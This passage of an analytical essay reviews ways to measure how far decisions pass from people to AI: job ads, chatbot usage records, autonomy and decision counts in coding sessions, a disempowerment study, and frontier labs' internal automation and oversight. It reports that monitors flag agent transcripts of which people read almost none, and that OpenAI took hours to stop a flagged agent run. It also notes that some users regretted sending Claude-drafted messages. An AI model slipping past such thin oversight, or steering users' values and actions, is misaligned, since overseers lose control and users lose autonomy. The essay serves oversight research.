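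The same formula would work for judgment if e were the share of ads that include a consequential decision. Chen and colleagues' data could help, because a language model scored each task for the consequences of error, which O*NET rates only for whole occupations. Since late 2023, Chinese ads have shifted towards higher-stakes work, again mostly because the mix of occupations changed. Across tasks, the consequences of error are almost uncorrelated with AI exposure (−0.06), so high-stakes tasks are about as exposed as low-stakes ones.

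These scores need more checking before anyone uses them as stakes weights. Chen and colleagues compared the model's scores with scores from other models, not with scores from people. The models' scores agreed least on how much a task depends on human qualities such as judgment, trust and accountability.

None of these studies counts ads that ask people to review, validate or oversee AI output, so it is unclear whether such requests are becoming more common. Chen and colleagues sort tasks into 26 kinds of action, including "testing & inspection" and "analysis & assessment", so they could look for tasks in which people inspect AI output. An increase in these requests would show that employers want people to check AI's work, but not whether those people can overrule it.

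### What a missing duty can mean

A job ad describes the part of the work that the employer wants a person to do, so when AI takes over a judgment, the only sign in the ads is that they stop mentioning it. Suppose an insurer's ads for claims handlers included "decide claims up to $10,000" in 2022 but not in 2026. AI might now decide those claims, or the insurer might have outsourced them, moved them to head office or bought ordinary software that applies rules written by its staff. The recruiter might also just have shortened the ad.

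The opposite mistake is also possible, because the line could stay in the ad for years after the handlers began signing whatever the AI recommends, especially if recruiters copy the previous ad. Some lines are too vague to be evidence either way, such as "other tasks assigned by leadership", which Chen and colleagues treat as boilerplate.

Ads also represent some workers far better than others. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with China's 2020 census:

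| Group | Share of workers | Share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural, forestry and fishing workers | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| Professionals and technicians | 10.4% | 21.0% |
| Managers | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Information and software industry | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Top two tiers of cities | 20.0% | 54.8% |

Managers are underrepresented in job postings, which is a particular problem for a measure of who decides. The most powerful positions are probably even rarer in the postings, because voters, governments and boards choose most ministers, judges and chief executives without a public job ad.

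A job ad also doesn't show that anyone was hired. If a hospital advertised for someone to check an AI's diagnoses and never filled the post, a researcher would still count the ad as evidence of human oversight. The number of ads can also rise because employers repost old vacancies or data companies add new sources. Chen and colleagues' data grew from 30 million ads for 2022 to 287 million for 2025, partly because their coverage of the sites grew, so they compare shares of ads rather than raw counts.

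### Following one job at one firm

A better design would compare ads for the same job at the same firm before and after the firm adopts AI for a known decision. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of duties comes close, but it splits every firm's ads at ChatGPT's release rather than at the firm's own adoption date. An ad for an AI integrator may show only that the firm is adopting AI somewhere, perhaps in marketing, when the decision being studied is in claims.

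A researcher could start with insurers that announced when they would begin using AI to assess claims. For each insurer, the researcher would pair claims handler ads from before and after that date that have the same title, location and seniority, and remove the requirements and boilerplate. Raters who couldn't see the dates would then mark each remaining duty as execution or evaluation and score its stakes.

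Finally, the estimate needs a comparison group. Suppose the share of job ads that list deciding claims as a duty falls from 60% to 40% at insurers that adopt AI, and from 58% to 50% at similar insurers that don't. The estimated effect of adoption is (40 − 60) − (50 − 58), or −12 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a job site's new template or the general spread of AI-written ads.

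Further checks could rule out some of the other explanations. If the same ads also stopped listing duties that the AI can't perform, such as visiting damaged homes, the recruiter had probably just rewritten the ads. If the insurer's ads for senior staff started to list deciding claims, senior staff had probably taken over that duty. Outsourcing is harder to detect from ads, so the researcher would also need to ask some of the insurers who decides claims now.

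Job postings would still miss some adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that employees may use AI even when their firm has not integrated it, which puts some AI users in the comparison group and makes the estimated effect smaller.

The design also needs an ad from after the adoption date. Since adopters cut junior employment mainly by hiring less, a firm where AI took over most of a junior job might never advertise that job again. The comparison would then leave out that firm and understate the loss of judgment.

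## What do records of AI use show about who decides?

Records of AI use can show more directly than job ads that a decision has passed to AI. Job ads can show this only by no longer mentioning the decision. If a claims handler pastes a claim into a chatbot and asks whether to pay it, the company that runs the chatbot has her question, the AI's answer and anything she wrote back. Much of the published evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic describes how people use Claude.

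### From a conversation to a task

People can't read millions of conversations, and privacy rules limit which ones a company's staff may see, so a language model reads them instead. *Economic primitives*, the Index report of January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), sampled a million conversations from Anthropic's chat app and a million records from its API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. Claude then answered a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, and Anthropic matched the transcripts to O*NET tasks. The chat sample included more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone accounted for 6%.

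*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, describes its matching procedure in more detail. It used about 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised each conversation in the style of an O*NET activity and wrote four rewordings. Software then ranked O*NET's 332 mid-level work activities by how close they were in meaning to the summaries. GPT-4o went down the ranking twenty activities at a time and marked each one as a match or not.

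The matches between conversations and activities are rough. Tomlinson and colleagues compared labels for 195 conversations on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with one another at about 0.51 and with the model at about 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right answer.

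Their procedure lists what the user wanted and what the AI did in each conversation. In 40% of conversations, the two lists have nothing in common. For example, a user may want to learn about a subject, while the AI explains and teaches. The lists could help researchers find delegated judgment. If a buyer wants to choose a supplier, and the AI compares four and recommends one, the user's goal is a decision and the AI's action is an evaluation. Researchers could pick out all the conversations with that combination, although the lists wouldn't show whether the buyer took the recommendation.

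### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how the person and the AI work together. It uses five types, in two groups.

| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends corrections as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
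| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

In its first API figures, published in September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use was automated, compared with about half of use in the chat app. The table lists the Index's figures since it began. The February 2026 chat figure comes from a trade article, PPC Land's *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

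| Data from | Chat, automation | Chat, augmentation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | "decreased sharply" |

The chat figures have moved back and forth without a clear trend. The fall in API automation looks more important, since businesses use the API to build Claude into their operations. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) mentions the fall but does not explain it in the main text. Businesses may have started keeping people more involved, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

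Several details in the March report fit that reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had come to make up a large share of API traffic, and it splits a job into many small calls. In January, Anthropic had analysed each API call as an isolated prompt and response, because the data doesn't link a call to earlier ones. If it did the same in March, it would often have given the classifier one step from the middle of a job, without the instruction that started it.

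Anthropic also reports that augmentation in the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply at the same time, more records must have matched none of the five types, as fragments of a longer job probably would. Anthropic describes the coding work that was moving to the API as more automated than the same work in chat, so the move should have raised the automation figure.

So classification probably explains a good part of the fall, but the March report doesn't give enough information to tell how much. The fall is therefore not good evidence that businesses took decisions back from AI.

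Even a consistent series would reveal little about how much judgment people delegate. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Conversely, suppose a benefits officer drafts a refusal and asks Claude whether it is fair. Claude replies that the evidence supports paying, and she pays. The exchange counts as validation, a form of augmentation, even though Claude's answer changed the outcome.

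### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, introduced a measure called observed exposure in 2026 to connect usage records to occupations. In its June 2026 Index report, Anthropic describes the measure as the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Customer service representatives score high, partly because companies use the API to automate support for payment and billing problems.

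Scores are far lower than those for potential exposure. In *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026), the median score across 756 occupations is 0 and the maximum is 0.75. The median is 0.52 on the version of Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score that counts added software in full.

In an Anthropic survey, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Part of the gap arises because the survey asked what AI could do, while the records show what people use it for. The survey also reached heavier users of AI.

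Observed exposure is a better guide to change than a rating of what AI could do, since it can't rise unless people use AI. But it doesn't distinguish between parts of a task. If one loan officer asks Claude to reword a refusal letter and another asks it which applicants to refuse, both might count as AI use for the same task.

### The autonomy score

In January 2026 Anthropic added a closer measure of delegated judgment. Claude rates each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy) according to how much the user leaves decisions to it. In June Anthropic broke the scores down by type of output. Calculations, translations and short answers to questions scored lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, because making them requires choosing among many possibilities.

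The June report compares Claude Code with the chat app and Cowork, an agent for general office work. The average autonomy score is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. People might use Claude Code for more open-ended work, so Anthropic also compared conversations that produced the same kind of output. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points. Anthropic estimates that about two thirds of the overall gap, or roughly 0.25 points, comes from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and the rest from a different mix of outputs.

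The difference between chat or Cowork and Claude Code is clearest in requests for blog posts and articles. The requests are similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single prompt from a person.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Claude Code sessions run on Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, far more often than the other conversations do (54% against 10%), and users might trust a stronger model more. But among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points.

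If that is right, people may hand over more decisions because their software makes it convenient, even if AI gets no better and nobody sets out to delegate. That is close to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people also choose their software. A writer who wants to hand off a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason, in which case her wish to delegate would explain her choice of product. Randomly assigning people to products would show whether the product itself causes them to delegate more.

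A more serious weakness for this purpose is that the score reflects how many ways Claude could have done the work, not how much the choice matters. "Should this patient go home today?" has a one-word answer, and short answers to questions are among the lowest-scoring outputs. A video game for a child's birthday would probably score near the top. Ranking conversations by autonomy could therefore put some of the most consequential judgments at the bottom.

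A single prompt is also ambiguous. It might be "write something about our new product", or two pages of instructions that specify the argument, the examples and the tone. Similarly, a user who goes through thirteen rounds of chat might only be asking for a catchier title each time.

### Who made the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) directly counts decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists all the meaningful decisions in each session and sorts them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

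On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was around 10, but it was about 8 in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Claude works for longer without checking in when it makes more of the plan, as one would expect if the attributions of decisions are roughly right.

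But long stretches of unsupervised work don't always mean the person has lost control. The classifier also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can put them all in one message and leave Claude to write it. Counting actions alone wouldn't distinguish her from someone who had let Claude choose the rules.

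These figures come closer than any others in usage records to d, the share of consequential judgments that AI settles. They still differ from d in several ways, and an invented session illustrates one of them. A letting agent asks Claude Code to build a tool that ranks applicants for flats. She decides to build it, chooses which records it will use and decides when it is finished, while Claude decides to add a score for employment history. Claude then makes eight of the ten execution decisions, including treating a missing credit record as a zero.

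By this count the session is quite typical, with the agent making 75% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The study doesn't weight decisions by their stakes, so the zero counts the same as the name of a file, even though it will put young people and recent immigrants at the bottom of the list for as long as anyone uses the tool. As with Gan's scores, a decision counted as execution can still involve a consequential judgment.

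The count can also miss agenda control. If Claude describes two ways to organise a database and the user picks one, a classifier could reasonably attribute the choice to the user. A transcript shows only the options Claude proposed, so finding out who settled the choice would take an experiment like Herdağdelen and colleagues' coin flip.

The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial part of activity. Including them would presumably lower the users' share of planning decisions. For example, if 30% of all sessions were unattended and people made only 10% of the planning decisions in them, the average across all sessions would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10%, or 52%. The real figures could be quite different, partly because someone who schedules an unattended job may have planned it in detail beforehand. But if people shift from attended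 to unattended use, the users' share in attended sessions could stay at 70% while their share of all planning decisions fell.

The averages pool seven months, so they don't show whether people made fewer of the decisions over that time. During those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Coding sessions may therefore become more informative about judgment in other jobs, since a data analysis often ends in a recommendation.

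Anthropic also suggests tracking how much users' knowledge of the subject improves their sessions. The classifier found verified success, meaning firm evidence of success such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic reasons that if this gap shrank, models would be starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. This indirect test is useful because it doesn't require determining who made each decision. But it tests only whether AI could supply the judgment, since an expert whose knowledge no longer improved the result might still make every decision herself.

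### Decisions in private life

Coding sessions contain few of the choices people make as partners, patients or parents. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from Claude's chat app in one week of December 2025. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

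- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

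Claude rated each from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At least one of the three appeared in moderate or severe form in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

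In a few cases the transcript showed that the harm had probably happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of harm involving users' actions in 0.018% of conversations and involving their beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following advice has little reason to tell the chatbot, and a person with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

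The second and third kinds of potential overlap with delegated judgment, but the definitions differ in an important case. Someone who asks Claude to make every decision, and gets decisions that suit her values, isn't situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself. All of those decisions would still count as delegated judgment, because Claude settled them. The rates from Sharma and colleagues therefore can't serve as estimates of d. Their scale also rates help with technical tasks as "none" for action distortion, so it might miss a professional who asks Claude which of two patients to treat first.

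Sharma and colleagues also looked at trends in over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rates also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. A change in who leaves ratings or in how much people are willing to confide may still explain it, and they don't attribute it to any one cause.

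Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. Ratings fell below average only when the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgments had already gone wrong. So an AI company that relied on user ratings would get little warning, and might train its models to make more decisions for people.

### Agents that people set up in advance

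These measures all come from exchanges between a person and an AI. People can also write instructions once and let an agent follow them repeatedly. Lee and colleagues argue that such instructions are better evidence of delegation than a chat, because a prompt may come from idle curiosity, while writing instructions takes effort and shows that the person means to hand the task over. They call the result delegated exposure.

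Their data come from GitHub, a code-sharing site where many users publish "skill files", each containing a description of a task and instructions for an agent to do it. Lee and colleagues started with 3.8 million files and kept 887,568 after removing duplicates, unusable files and files unrelated to work. They used a language model to convert each file's description and each O*NET task statement into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skill files, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

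Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and management analysts rank third. Oral surgeons score lowest, at 0.041. Scores rise with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay among those that need a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether these professionals are unable to write their work down as instructions or prefer not to.

Because the index averages similarity across all skill files, it gives higher scores to tasks that sound like the average file. If people had published 1,000 skill files for a task, each with a similarity of 0.8, and the other 886,568 files had a similarity of 0.05, the task would score about 0.051. If nobody had written a skill file for another task, but its businesslike wording gave it a similarity of 0.15 to every file, it would score 0.15, almost three times as high. Counting the files that closely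 match each task would fit the idea of delegated exposure better.

This may be one reason why the index correlates more strongly with a measure of what AI could do (0.56) than with observed exposure, a measure of what people do with it (0.26). Lee and colleagues also suggest that people bother to write a skill file only where AI works reliably. They repeated the analysis with about 53,000 skills from a different site and got similar results, but the same averaging would affect both analyses.

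A skill file also isn't proof that anyone delegated a judgment. Its author may never have used it, or may work in a different occupation from the one the file is matched to. And if the file contains only a fixed rule, such as rejecting expense claims over $200 without a receipt, the judgment is still the author's.

The text of the files could be more useful than their number, because each file contains full instructions. A researcher could check whether they include a step where the agent must stop and ask a person before it sends a payment or rejects an applicant. The share of files with such a step, recorded every year, would show whether people who build agents are keeping fewer decisions for themselves. This measure would cover only the intentions of people who publish their files.

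### Claude as its own judge

In Anthropic's studies, Claude rates conversations in which Claude took part. It might, for instance, describe its own suggestion as the user's idea, or fail to notice that it left something out. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in finding that people remain in charge.

Anthropic checked the January measures, including autonomy, by comparing Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback and, for the API, on internal and synthetic data. It revised or dropped the measures that did badly, and describes the rest as right in direction but not exact. They may be accurate enough to compare products, but a small change from one year to the next could easily be measurement error.

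For the coding study, Anthropic checked some labels against automatic records. Of the sessions that the classifier labeled as writing or changing code, over 90% had code changes in the records. This method can check labels for the type of work, but no automatic record shows who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions, and says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. But agreement between models is weak evidence that the labels are correct, as Gan's comparison with human labelers showed.

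Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater who always answered "mild" would fail only on cases the human rated severe.

A better check would be to have several people list the decisions in the same few hundred short sessions and say who made each one, then compare their answers with those of Claude and another company's model. If the people couldn't agree, the 70% figure would depend heavily on whose idea of a decision the classifier had learned.

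The sample contains only people who use Claude, a limit that better ratings wouldn't fix. In Anthropic's June survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude mostly for other things. Many respondents also named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. So these records include few of the decisions that managers make about other people, which matter a great deal for disempowerment. Those decisions may not be passing to AI yet, or may be passing to software from other companies.

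The records also cover only the conversation itself. Anthropic can't see whether anyone used or discarded the code Claude wrote. A log could show that Claude recommended refusing a claim, but the refusal itself would be in the insurer's files. An insurer could link those files to the logs and find out how often its handlers' decisions matched Claude's advice, which no AI company could learn from its own logs.

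## What did AI companies find when they measured their own work?

AI companies have records of what their models suggested and of what their staff then did, the two kinds of records an insurer would need to link. In September 2026 Anthropic used its own records to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. This is the most developed example so far of an organisation listing its tasks and rating who leads each one.

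### How Anthropic rated its tasks

The rating scale comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI wanted to track the automation of AI research but found the Labor Department's database too coarse. The closest occupation has fifteen tasks, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, splitting a task wherever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and rated each from 0 to 5.

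| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person still makes the calls |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
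| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic kept the levels but made a new list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

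For August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. So in roughly two thirds of the work, Claude did large parts of it while people still made the decisions.

The rise since February looks larger when measured as the share of work that AI leads than it would as an average level. If a quarter of the work moves from level 3 to level 4, the share that AI leads rises by 25 percentage points, but the average level rises by only 0.25. A slightly more generous reading of "leads" could also move many borderline tasks into that share at once, and here one Claude model was judging the work of other Claude models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the measures prototypes, and that comparing companies would require common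 methods and independent checks.

The share also depends on how much each task counts. Weighting by time, for example, would give very little weight to a rare decision such as whether to release a model.

The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is more relevant to delegated judgment than most exposure scores are. At level 3, a person makes decisions throughout the task, while at level 4 they mainly approve the result. When a task moves from level 3 to level 4, people probably stop making many of the small decisions in it, which fits the finding that Claude makes most of the execution decisions in coding sessions. But level 4 includes both a researcher who studies the result for a day and one who approves it without reading it.

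### Doing, reviewing and deciding

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It separates execution, review and decision-making, which a single automation level mixes together. Execution is the work itself, such as writing code or generating training data. Review is monitoring AI agents and checking their work. Decision-making covers both setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorising (approving steps whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as releasing a model).

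AI companies have delegated execution furthest. Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

The figures for human review look even more extreme. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts, at most one in a million of that total. Pistillo and colleagues infer that at OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of agents' coding work went to a person.

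These figures cover only dedicated safety review, so they leave out the reviewing engineers do when they read Claude's code before adding it to the codebase. The denominators also count harmless actions. If agents ran twice as many harmless file searches next month, the human share would halve even if people checked the same important work. Pistillo and colleagues themselves warn that ratios of human to AI activity no longer represent delegation well.

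Evidence about workload is easier to interpret. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so what Aghion and Tirole call real authority may be moving to the agents. Meanwhile, hiring managers at Anthropic have begun to emphasize autonomy and judgment more. These findings are compatible, because people with too much to read need good judgment about what to check.

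Decision-making is the least delegated of the three. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the broader research directions, and that senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the rise in Claude's "leads" share to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. The 26% figure can't show that, because it is a total across all kinds of task. If there were 100 equally weighted kinds of task and five were high-level decisions, the total would be 26% whether Claude led all five and 21 of the others, or none of the five and 26 of the others. The definition of "leads" also has a person making the high-level request and approving the result. In a footnote, they draw the more modest conclusion that people plausibly no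 longer have to make the granular decisions along the way, which seems right.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project that provides better evidence. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

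Anthropic concludes that setting direction was the only meaningful human role in the project. But Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of setting direction, so by their definition the agents did some of it. Two companies could report opposite results about the same project if they defined "setting direction" differently. The rubric also matters, because whoever wrote it had already decided what would count as success, much like the person who chooses a bank's fraud threshold.

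### What Apollo wants companies to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report several measures of review and decision-making to governments or the public.

| Function | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Review | Share of deliberately planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch |
| Review | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
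| Setting direction | Automation level for each kind of task, marking any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Setting direction | Computing power that agents can spend on experiments without approval, and their access to training runs and evaluations |
| Authorising | List of decisions reserved for people |
| Authorising | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override |
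| Authorising | Description of any case in which an AI made a reserved decision |

Reporting automation levels for each kind of task would resolve the ambiguity in the 26%. Epoch AI's list includes choosing the next experiment and deciding whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it leaves out safety decisions such as relaxing the monitoring of agents, which would have to be added.

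The measure of computing power resembles the scale of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track. It should be easier to collect inside an AI company, where computers log every job, than across an economy. But it measures how much computing power agents are allowed to use, and they might use only a little of that.

A list of decisions reserved for humans describes their formal authority. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't specified which. Even a clear list wouldn't show whether people think for themselves before approving, so Pistillo and colleagues pair the list with the test of flawed proposals.

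In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A statistician counting human reviews would record a prompt review and miss the delay that followed, which timing data can reveal.

### Choosing well is not the same as being in charge

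Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could make some of the decisions that researchers still make. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

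Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so it stresses that this isn't a fair contest between people and AI. On another 127 moments when the researcher's step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

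The improvement between models is more informative than the win rate, since every model was tested on the same moments. But the judge knew only how the researcher's choices had turned out. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so some that looked sensible might have failed too.

More importantly for disempowerment, the test measures Claude's skill at judgment, not how much judgment researchers delegate to it. The researcher made the decision in every session. Researchers could keep choosing every step even if Claude's win rate rose from 64% to 95% next year, or they could start accepting all its suggestions while the rate was still 64%. Like an exposure score, the result is mainly useful for deciding where to look for delegation.

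### What an outside evaluator could check

Companies that measure their own work can make mistakes or describe the results too favourably. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the survey was weak evidence for it.

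METR later got much closer access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, until late October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

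METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's main benchmark index, improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

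The access let METR compare what Anthropic had written privately and publicly. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public August report, but conceded in the private version that it might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

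Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the project.

The redactions limit how well readers can check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

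Even an unredacted estimate of speed would not show whether people or agents make the decisions. Progress could double because agents quickly run experiments that people choose, or because agents choose better experiments themselves. Well-specified tasks are also ones where someone has already set the goal and the criteria for success.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post that introduced the automation measure, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could rate a sample of the 378 narrowest categories and compare their ratings with Claude's.

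### Hospitals, banks and ministries

The split between doing, reviewing and deciding would carry over most easily to other organisations. The examples below show how it might look in three of them.

| Function | Hospital | Bank | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Draft a discharge summary | Write up a loan application | Draft a regulation |
| Review | Check the summary against the patient's record | Check the write-up against the applicant's accounts | Check the draft against existing law |
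| Setting direction | Set the criteria for intensive care | Set lending policy | Choose which problems to regulate |
| Authorising | Send the patient home | Approve the loan | Sign the regulation |

Other organisations may not delegate these functions in the same order as AI companies, which handed over execution first and have kept authorisation longest. A bank, for example, could let software approve small loans while its staff still interview applicants and chase missing documents. Researchers who assume that decisions are always delegated last might not look for delegated approvals until execution is mostly automated.

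The method of listing tasks would need more work elsewhere. Anthropic could draw on written records because so much of its work happens in code, documents and Slack. In a hospital, two doctors might decide in a corridor to stop a treatment and record only the result. A task list made from documents would include writing discharge summaries but miss many of the conversations in which doctors decided whom to discharge. Researchers would have to add the missing tasks by watching people work and interviewing them. They would also need to combine records from several software vendors and get permission to let a model read patients' files.

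Stakes also matter more outside the lab. A poorly chosen experiment usually wastes some computing power, and the researcher can run another, but a patient sent home too early may die. A hospital that copied Anthropic's scale would therefore need to add weights for stakes.

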